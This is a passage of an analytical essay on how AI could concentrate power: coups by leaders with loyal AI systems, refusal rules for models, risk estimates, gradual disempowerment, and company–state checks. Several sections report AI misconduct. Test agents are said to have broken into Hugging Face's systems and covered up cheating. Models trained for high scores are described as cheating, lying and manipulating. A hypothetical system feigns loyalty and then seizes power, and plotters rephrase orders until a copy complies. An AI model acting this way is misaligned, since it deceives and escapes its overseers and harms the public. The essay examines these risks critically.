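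A successful plotter would also be safer than earlier dictators. La Boétie's tyrant had to keep five or six favourites happy, and any of them might turn on him. Forethought points out that a ruler with loyal AI systems could replace even his closest allies once he had won. That possibility gives potential allies good reason to hesitate before helping him.

### Illustration: a hundred helpers or five

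The following numbers are invented, to show why the number of helpers matters. Suppose that a plot needs 100 people, that any one of them can ruin it by refusing, and that each refuses with a probability of 5 per cent, whatever the others do. The chance that they all comply is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The five are no worse than the hundred, and each is just as likely to refuse.

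The result depends heavily on the assumption that one refusal is enough to stop the plot. On average, five of the hundred helpers will refuse, but if the plotters can manage without any ten, they will have enough people nearly 99 per cent of the time. On the day of a coup, plotters can usually manage without a few soldiers, because another crew can drive the tank. A single refusal is more dangerous to them during planning, when one person who talks can alert the government. So machines would help a plotter most by reducing the number of people who have to know about the plot in advance.

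Each person's decision to refuse also depends on what others do. The officers Singh describes watch one another, so they tend to comply or refuse together. This worked against the plotters in Moscow, but it has often helped plotters elsewhere.

Copies of one AI model would be an extreme case. If the developer has trained the model to refuse an order to attack a parliament, nearly every copy should refuse. Without that training, perhaps none will. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer has built in a refusal that works. The chance that every copy complies is then about 95 per cent, whether there are 100 copies or 100,000. A single design decision can remove every refusal or make every copy refuse, and no human army has ever had such universal refusal.

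Real copies can respond differently to the same order, depending on its wording and on chance. This probably helps the plotter, because he can try different wordings in private until a copy complies, whereas a colonel who refuses may report him. The plotter loses this advantage if the system keeps records that he cannot delete and someone else reads them.

Forethought proposes that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers, which would restore some of the lost independence. If three providers each had an independent, even chance of building in a refusal that worked, the chance that all three would fail is one in eight. But they might fail together if they trained their systems to the same government specification. A plotter might also need only one provider's systems, if those controlled enough weapons. Forethought therefore adds that no single person should direct enough military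 AI to stage a coup.

### Teaching AI systems to refuse

If one design decision can make AI systems refuse everywhere they are used, the obvious remedy is to require it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They call agents that lack this restraint "AI henchmen". Forethought also wants rules requiring AI systems to follow the law, and requiring those used in AI research to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or bypass security.

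The events in Moscow show how hard such a rule would be to apply. The vice-president claimed to be acting under the Soviet constitution, which allowed him to take over if the president could not do his job. A law-following system would have had to find out whether Gorbachev was really ill, while the plotters controlled the telephone lines to his house, and to choose between the committee's decrees and Yeltsin's, which contradicted them. The Alpha officers did not need to settle any of this to see that an assault would kill many people.

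Some steps towards a coup are legal. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but the managers say these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical instructions that no law forbids, including some that help prepare a coup. A leader can also change the law first. In 1933 the German parliament, with storm troopers in the chamber, passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. After that, a system that checked only whether an order had a legal basis would have had few grounds to refuse the cabinet's orders.

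A broader rule would tell AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders as well as illegal ones. Anthropic published such a rule in January 2026 in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusals have stopped earlier seizures of power, and tells Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure even if Anthropic asks. A rule against illegitimate orders includes cases that the law doesn't cover, but people disagree much more about which orders are illegitimate than about which are illegal, especially during a constitutional crisis. A model that was too quick to judge orders illegitimate could obstruct an elected government that was only doing something unusual.

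Obedience to the law could be dangerous in a country with bad laws. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an officer in charge of a border crossing in East Berlin, faced a growing crowd. He could not get clear instructions from his superiors, so he opened the gate without permission. A machine guard built to follow East German law would have kept it shut. A rule that makes machines refuse to take part in a coup in a democracy could also make them reliably enforce a dictatorship's laws, unless it allows refusals like Jäger's.

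Whoever writes the rule therefore has a good deal of power. If the developer writes it, a private company decides what an army will refuse to do. If the government writes it into a contract, the rule may come from the person it is supposed to restrain. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for how these risks will materialise. A legislature is better placed to write the rule than either, because it has to debate the rule in public and does not command the troops. But it would have to write the rule before a crisis, and in enough detail to leave the executive no gaps to fill.

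The rule is also another of Madison's parchment barriers unless someone checks that it is followed. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make the models break their rules, that auditors examine the training data and code for signs of hidden loyalty, and that security be strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from obtaining a version without the safeguards. Anyone who controls a model's parameters can train the refusal out again, whereas nobody can change the consciences of a whole army overnight, even though human consciences are less reliable. The auditors would therefore have to be sure that the army was running the same version they had tested.

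Ball suggests a different kind of check, in which people can trace high-stakes actions by an AI system back to a responsible person or organisation. This would deter an official who expects to face a court afterwards much more than it would deter a plotter who expects to control the courts.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. It replies that he could not remove all of them alone, and that some leaders think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. It also argues that powerful people should want these safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to stage a coup. This last argument is persuasive for a company director or a general who fears his rivals, but less so for a president who already expects to have the best systems.

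### A 23 per cent chance

Estimates of the likelihood of such an outcome are still rough. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym through Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

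Someone who doubts these assumptions can't use the 23 per cent as it stands. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both hold, the cases where they do contribute about 11.5 percentage points to her overall estimate. She would still have to add something for the cases where one or both fail.

Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. The figure for company leaders is about 8 per cent, mainly because a company's own government would notice its growing power and could stop it. This explanation is plausible today, when the government has the police and the army, but it would be weaker if the government relied on the company's AI systems to monitor the company.

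The estimates come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, about smaller questions. Breaking a question up in this way can make an answer look firmer than it is. Suppose a route to power has three steps, and someone gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The route then has a 12.5 per cent chance. Few people could say why a step like "the courts permit it" deserves 50 per cent rather than 60, but raising all three guesses to 60 per cent increases the result to 21.6 per cent. Lowering them all to 40 per cent reduces it to 6.4 per cent.

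Nobody can use past cases to correct these guesses. Singh could count how many coups had succeeded, but nobody has observed a superintelligence or a group of 25 people who controlled the world's future. The 23 per cent is therefore one well-informed person's judgement, and nonplus calls the ranges around it wide.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects more generally to putting precise-looking probabilities on an AI catastrophe. Its authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, have spent much of their careers arguing against environmentalists' predictions of disaster. They want people to examine the paths to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind each number, and they expect the new risks to look much more like old ones than the forecasters admit. The criticism only partly applies to nonplus, who sets out the paths one by one and lists the questions that would most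 change the estimates. A reader who rejects every percentage can still use the paths to see which obstacles would have to fail. The expectation that new risks will resemble old ones fits quite well here, because a head of government using a new weapon to escape legal limits is a very old risk.

### Slow armies and rival users

The most practical objection is that armies adopt new technology slowly, because they test weapons for years and commanders dislike giving up control. Forethought agrees that armed forces will be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but expects competition with other countries to hurry them. Armies have been cautious at some times in the past and hurried by competition at others, and a war would probably speed up adoption.

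Slow adoption would make a robot coup harder and give legislatures time to write rules before the robots arrived. But a coup could succeed without a fully automated army. If machines made up only a few battalions, the human soldiers in the rest would have to decide whether to fight them. Singh's work suggests that many would wait to see who was winning, and it would take courage to attack machines that could not be persuaded. Slow adoption by the military also would not prevent a leader from using loyal AI in tax offices, police records and broadcasting.

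Another objection is that opposition parties, courts, regional governments and newspapers will have AI too, and could use it to spot a plot and organise against it. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks the world is better off with several competing AI efforts. Forethought also wants developers to share their systems' capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them to itself.

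This would help a great deal before a coup, when the main problem is finding out what is happening. A legislature with good AI advice might notice that a contract for military robots did not specify whose orders took priority. It would help less once fighting began, because a court with an excellent AI system would still have no armed forces. The protection also depends on rivals having systems of similar quality, and so partly on how many projects build them. Ball adds that spreading the technology as widely as possible is also dangerous, since a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands of others would not be well balanced either.

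### If the machines do not obey

Some researchers think the larger danger is that AI systems will seize power for themselves. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

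His estimate and nonplus's answer different questions. The 23 per cent assumes that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, while the coin flip concerns a headlong race in which nobody has made sure of that. A person could consistently accept both, worrying about AI takeover while alignment remained unsolved and about coups once somebody had solved it. According to TechRadar, Altman names both takeover and coups as ways that AI could go badly wrong.

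Christiano's evidence includes a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course. Breakthrough Journal says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but it accepts that they violated instructions and covered up cheating. On either reading, a would-be dictator who fears that his soldiers might refuse orders should still hesitate to replace them with systems like these, because the systems might do something he never ordered.

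But unreliable machines do not protect the public as soldiers who refuse orders can. The Alpha officers held back because of what they were asked to do. A system that disobeys because its training went wrong is not especially likely to disobey at the right moment. Forethought also considers a plotter who trusts a system that is only pretending to share his aims, and thinks his coup might well succeed until the system took power from him.

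The remedies for the two dangers also conflict. People who fear an AI takeover generally want systems that their operators can always correct or switch off, while people who fear a coup want systems that sometimes refuse their operators. A partial answer is to let a system openly decline an order but never deceive its operators, sabotage their work or resist being retrained. A coup leader could then respond to a refusal by ordering the engineers to retrain the system. Whether the system kept refusing would depend on whether the engineers obeyed, and on whether anyone outside the leader's control had to approve the change.

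## Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work

People could lose their influence over a government without a coup. If machines did most of a country's work, its rulers would need its people less and might gradually stop listening to them, even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces the people on whom these depend. They think it could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

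### Taxes, soldiers and the vote

The argument rests on the historical claim that governments have needed their people's taxes, labour and military service, so the people could ask for something in return. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that kings who wanted money for war had to bargain with the subjects who had it, and that representative institutions grew partly out of this bargaining. Kulveit and colleagues add that a modern economy needs educated workers and a mass army needs motivated soldiers, so governments had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. In their view, this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations. Montesquieu had earlier written that a ruler can levy heavier taxes the freer his subjects are.

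History doesn't fit the claim perfectly. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, after millions had served in the First World War. Women gained the vote only if they were over 30 and met a property qualification, which excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. The government had badly needed their work, so need alone can't explain who won the vote.

A ruler who needs people's labour may also force them to provide it, as American slaveholders did. After the Black Death, a labour shortage helped English peasants escape serfdom. Much of eastern Europe was also short of labour, but landlords there tied peasants more tightly to the land over the following centuries. People gain bargaining power only if they can withhold their work or take it elsewhere. The claim therefore applies best to countries where workers are already free to strike, resign or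 emigrate, which include today's democracies.

### Influence that nobody has to exercise

People control markets and governments explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think an implicit kind of control matters more. It exists because markets and governments cannot function without people, and nobody has to exercise it on purpose. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

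Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas provide because customers have money. Most customers have money because somebody pays for their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI could do that other work too, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Firms that insisted on human decisions might be too slow to compete. Workers and employers might also stop paying for training years before a machine could do the job, because they expected it soon would.

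In the milder version of this future, people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. At least at first, though, people with wants of their own would still own most of the machines. Until AI systems controlled money themselves, the economic part of the argument would be more about a few people gaining power over the rest than about humanity losing power to machines.

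Customs and beliefs have also depended on people to adopt them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread even without healthy people to believe it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Users published the conversations, which became training data for later models, and people found it easy to get other companies' models to act the same way. This shows that a pattern can spread between models, although people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining.

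A government depends on people to provide revenue, enforce its laws, and write and interpret them. The last section described what could happen when soldiers and police become unnecessary. AI could also make the law harder for people to influence. Politicians would still vote on bills, but they might rely on AI systems to propose and draft them and to explain existing law.

A government could come to depend less on revenue from its people even if they paid as much as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a government collects $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from ordinary people's work and spending. A general strike that stops a tenth of this activity costs the government $8 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies then pay an extra $320 billion in tax and all other revenue stays the same, the same strike costs the government $8 billion out of $420 billion,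 or less than 2 per cent. Nobody has become poorer, but the strikers have lost about three-quarters of their bargaining power over the budget. The AI companies have gained a great deal of bargaining power, because they can now threaten to withhold most of the government's revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with the obvious remedy of using one part of society to repair another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, the burden would shift to the state. People who once paid for the government would live on its payments, giving it economic power over them just as it came to need them less. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to defend it in the others.

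*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios and notes that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That is a big assumption, because investors might stop paying for new data centres if mass unemployment cut consumer spending or caused unrest. But governments might pay for them instead, especially if they feared falling behind a military rival.

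### Oil states as a test

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They compare a future economy run by AI to the economy of a country that depends on oil. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to educate its people or build roads for their businesses, and it can buy off the few whose support it needs. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to behave the same way once AI earns more for them than people do. They want AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and want ordinary people to have it, so that people remain worth investing in.

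Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether its oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, earlier score, the share of Muslims in the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that depending on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduced the demand for a say in government, oil money paid for security forces, and people were slower to move into the kinds of work that help them to organise.

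Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can mistake other differences between countries for the effect of oil, since a regression can't allow for every way in which Kuwait differs from Denmark. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), they used data on 168 countries, some of it going back to 1800, to test whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

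In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until that decade, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and the money began to reach rulers directly. This explanation fits the theory well, but Andersen and Ross proposed it after seeing the earlier results. There is stronger evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies.

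Norway is the best-known exception. It had a parliament from 1814 and votes for all adults from 1913, long before the discovery of its first large oil field in 1969. Its government puts its oil revenue into a national fund and aims, over time, to spend no more than the fund's expected real return, now about 3 per cent a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and work outside the oil industry pays for most public spending, so the government still needs its citizens' work. Norway's example shows that a strong democracy can survive a huge windfall, but not that one can survive when the government no longer needs that work.

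AI could in some respects have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still has to recruit soldiers, police and engineers, whereas advanced AI might do these jobs too. But private companies own the leading AI systems, so a government would get the income from them only by taxing or nationalising the companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, private ownership would make a large difference. A government that seized its country's AI companies to protect the public could end up with the kind of income that has helped oil-rich autocrats.

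The small Gulf states show that people whose work is needed can still be powerless. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, close to nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the private sector's work and have few political rights. The state can deport those who make trouble and replace them with new recruits. Citizens receive well-paid public jobs and generous benefits but have little power to change their rulers.

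### Facial recognition and protest

People who have lost their economic bargaining power can still protest. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja and three co-authors studied how Chinese local governments use facial recognition against protest. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They found that after unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI, usually in the next quarter.

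It was harder to tell whether the cameras worked, since governments buy them where they already expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, because people protest more on fine days and governments can't control when those occur. Where governments had bought more of the technology, good weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. The companies that won contracts also released about 49 per cent more software products in the following two years, including products for commercial customers. Government spending on repression therefore helped to fund better AI, some of which could be used for further repression.

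The study covers local protests in a state that was already authoritarian, and it counts them from news reports, so it may miss protests that censors kept out of the news. It can't show that cameras would save a government from a nationwide revolt. A related paper by the same four researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. The same pattern did not appear for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. The buyers' political institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the purchases, though the paper can't establish that the cameras caused the decline.

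Democracies use similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that allow abuse in democracies and autocracies alike, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to vary a great deal between kinds of government. They also found that dividing a system among many organisations could make abuse harder to correct, because each could blame the others. Having several centres of power doesn't help much if none is responsible for the result. The study can't show how common the problem is, because it covers only six cases, chosen partly because enough public information existed about them.

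### Elections that decide little

The older writers mostly feared a state that did too much. Tocqueville's mild despot took over its citizens' affairs, and Mill's bureaucracy employed everyone able to run a bank or a railway. But a government could stop depending on its citizens' work without taking over anything. Private companies could replace their workers with machines while the courts stay open, newspapers print what they like and everybody keeps the vote. The constitution and everyone's legal rights would stay the same, but officials would gradually have less to lose by ignoring people.

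In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes how this might look. In her scenario, elections continue in a country like the United States, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with AI systems. Large technology companies run those systems and have biased them, so the parties nominate candidates who approve of what the companies do. Almost nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. A few very wealthy people decide foreign policy, choose what the country invests in and shape what everyone else hears.

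Unlike a coup, this doesn't require anyone to break the law at a particular moment, so nobody can point to the day democracy ended. Hadshar worries most that people will lose the ability to understand what is happening, either because change is too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse them. Her scenario also requires rival parties and companies to fail. An opposition party could gain votes by exposing the biased systems if it knew about them and could reach voters through a channel those companies didn't control. She says that if AI stopped improving at its present level, she would worry only about a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

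### Rights without bargaining power

People's rights often outlast their usefulness to the economy. Politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut pensions, and severely disabled people have the same right to a trial as anyone else. Judges and officials respect these rights partly because they believe in them, and Hume thought that governments rest on belief of this kind. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and have parents to support, and no country has yet tried to maintain everybody's rights when hardly anybody works.

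Owning assets could partly replace the bargaining power that citizens get from work. If most citizens held shares in AI companies, the profits would reach them without passing through a government budget. But Hadshar points out that a person's ability to work is hard to take away without locking the person up. A government can tax, freeze or confiscate shares much more easily.

Alaska has tried something like this on a small scale. Since 1982 the state has paid each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, which cut each payment from roughly $2,000 to $1,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised full payments, but the legislature has mostly paid less. Voters could still punish a politician who cut their dividend, but their share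 of the oil wealth was less secure than many had thought.

Citizens could also use AI to organise and to check on officials. A neighbourhood group with a good AI system could read a thousand pages of planning documents in an afternoon, or find every household affected by a benefits error. This would help most where voters can still remove the officials responsible. Where they can't, a well-documented complaint may achieve nothing, and the government may use its own AI systems to identify the organisers before they first meet.

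Slow adoption of AI would give legislatures time to act, as it would against a coup. They could give people shares in AI companies, require a human official to answer for certain decisions, or write protections into the constitution while workers still have the power to demand them. They would also need to know when to act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

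### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether humanity should hand its decisions to AI. In October Dean Ball of OpenAI gave a lecture at Harvard on what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

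Ball explained how it might happen in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture. OpenAI published the essay in November as his personal view. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and decide where to invest better than any competitor that still uses people. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop interfering. If this happens throughout the economy, people give up control of commerce without deciding to. This is close to the economic argument of Kulveit and colleagues, though Ball works for a company that sells such systems.

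Other people would hand over control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her essay isn't evidence of how many people in the industry think this way. She also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it shared their aims. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that, and when most of humanity would have agreed to hand over control.

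Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in an essay on X on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*). He rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. He thought that AI could give everyone more control over their lives, but that the whole industry would probably have to change course.

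Three days later, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report based partly on unnamed sources. Mills wrote that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and connected this view with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei had said in an interview that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. But Mills also reported Amodei's view that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

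Amodei replied on X the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it finish a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products as Anthropic. Axios stood by its report.

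The quotations from Amodei mostly support him, since a machine that drives a car doesn't govern anyone. The passage on distributing resources fits his distinction less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. His distinction also doesn't answer this section's argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if no one lets AI govern, because machines will do the driving, drug design and programming that Amodei is willing to automate.

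Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* also objects that a democratic process would have begun by asking people whether they wanted this technology at all. When Anthropic helped to consult about 1,000 Americans on the rules for its model, the company decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. Elected governments have seldom held a vote on a new technology before it arrived, and nobody voted on the steam engine. But steam engines made factory owners need workers more, which gave workers a way to press for the right to vote afterwards.

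In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Amodei's reply matches what Amodei has said publicly before, but doubts that any of the companies knows how to keep people in control once superintelligent systems exist. He thinks the proposed alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he can find is not building such systems.

According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Amodei's own answer is for governments, companies, individuals and society at large to share the decisions about how much AI may do alone, depending on the use. He also suggests slowing or pausing some automation to give workers time to adapt. Montesquieu would have recognised the idea of sharing decisions, but he would have asked what each party could do if the others ignored it. A government can ban a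 product and a company can withdraw one, but individuals whose work nobody needs would have to rely on their votes and whatever they own.

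## Private companies as a check on the state: the East India Company and Anthropic

A company that can withdraw its product has leverage over any government that wants that product, and this may protect people who have no leverage themselves. Max Weber gave a general reason to value such leverage in "Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany" (1918). He thought that neither governments nor large companies could do without bureaucracy any longer, so he asked what could still restrain the officials.

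Weber traced officials' power to knowledge. They have technical training, and their posts give them facts about public business that outsiders cannot get. They can protect those facts by declaring them official secrets, which Weber considered a bureaucracy's most important means of power. An outside engineer who can answer an official's technical argument still can't dispute facts in a file he has never seen. Weber wanted parliamentary committees to have the right to demand files and cross-examine officials under oath, a right the German parliament lacked.

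Weber also saw private business as a restraint on the state. Many socialists hoped that public ownership would free workers from their employers. Weber replied that the directors of a nationalised mine would be officials too, and that workers would find it harder to win a strike against the state. While industry stayed in private hands, state and company officials belonged to separate hierarchies and could, to some extent, check each other. Nationalisation would merge them into one hierarchy. He compared the result to ancient Egypt, but thought a modern bureaucracy would be more efficient and so harder to escape.

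Weber worried that no other organisation would have the staff and information to contradict the state. Hayek later worried that a person the state refused to hire would have no other employer. But Weber's argument shows only that separate bureaucracies can restrain each other. They may share the profits instead, and a company strong enough to resist a government may start to rule people itself.

### The company that governed Bengal

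Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, but it came to govern as well. Its army helped to defeat the Mughal emperor's forces in 1764, and the next year he granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company ran courts there, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the Company went on collecting the land tax. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal soon afterwards, thought that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, yet he reported that the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768.

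Edmund Burke attacked the East India Company in the House of Commons in December 1783, saying that it had broken every treaty it had made in India and ruined every prince who trusted it. He was supporting a bill by Charles James Fox to put the Company under commissioners named by Parliament. The directors objected that this would violate their charter. Burke answered that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power, whereas the Company's was "a charter to establish monopoly, and to create power". He argued that anyone who holds political power holds it in trust for the people under it, so Parliament could take power back from a company that abused it.

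The Lords rejected the bill after George III let them know that he would regard its supporters as his enemies. Opponents had also objected that Fox's friends would control the Company's valuable appointments. This objection had some merit, because a government that takes power away from a company usually keeps that power for itself.

By the time Mill defended the Company, Parliament had created a Board of Control, whose ministers could alter the directors' orders, in 1784 and ended the Company's trade in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, ministers proposed to abolish the Company and govern India directly. Mill, one of its most senior officials, drafted its petition to Parliament in 1858. He pointed out that ministers had always had final authority through the Board, and so shared the blame for any failures. He also reminded Parliament that ministers answerable to it had lost an empire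 in America while the Company was acquiring one in Asia. Parliament ended the Company's rule anyway, and Mill declined a seat on the council that replaced it.

In the eighteenth chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, he argued that a British minister in charge of India answers to British voters who know almost nothing about the country. The minister seldom stays in office long enough to learn much about it, and hears more from English settlers and a few fluent members of Parliament than from Indians. The directors had no business except India, and Parliament had left them very little to gain by governing it badly. They drafted the orders and the Board reviewed them, so each had to justify itself to the other.

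Mill and Burke disagree less than they seem to, because the Company had changed between their times. Burke was describing a trading company with little supervision, but by the time Mill defended it, it had stopped trading and become a supervised office. Still, Mill was defending his employer, and the arrangement restrained ministers less than he suggested. In 1838 ministers and the governor-general took Britain into a disastrous war in Afghanistan without consulting the directors as a body, and charged most of the cost to Indian taxpayers. Mill argued that the Company protected Indians from British politicians, but Indians had no representatives of their own choosing to protect them from the Company. He never proposed giving them any power to reject decisions made for them, because he believed they were not ready for representative government.

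### A check or a second ruler

Montesquieu's distinction between rejecting a measure and enacting one helps to separate a company that checks a government from one that rules. A shipowner who refuses to carry the king's troops is rejecting a measure, and the king can hire another ship. The East India Company was enacting one when it set a Bengali farmer's tax. The farmer could lose his land if he did not pay, and he had no other government to turn to.

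A company's refusal to supply the government can be a modest check in a competitive market, but close to rule if the company has a monopoly. A shipowner with the only fleet in the country could tell the king which wars to fight by threatening to keep his ships in harbour. It also matters whether anybody can judge the company's conduct, as Burke wanted Parliament to do. In 2026 a dispute between the US government and an AI company raised all these questions.

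### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had passed an 18-month vetting for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

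In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

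The word "lawful" left the Department wide discretion. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it bought Americans' phone-location data from commercial brokers and did not think it needed a warrant. Analysts can look up only a few people by hand, but an AI system could combine such records for millions. The main American rule on autonomous weapons was the Department's own directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and which a secretary can rewrite.

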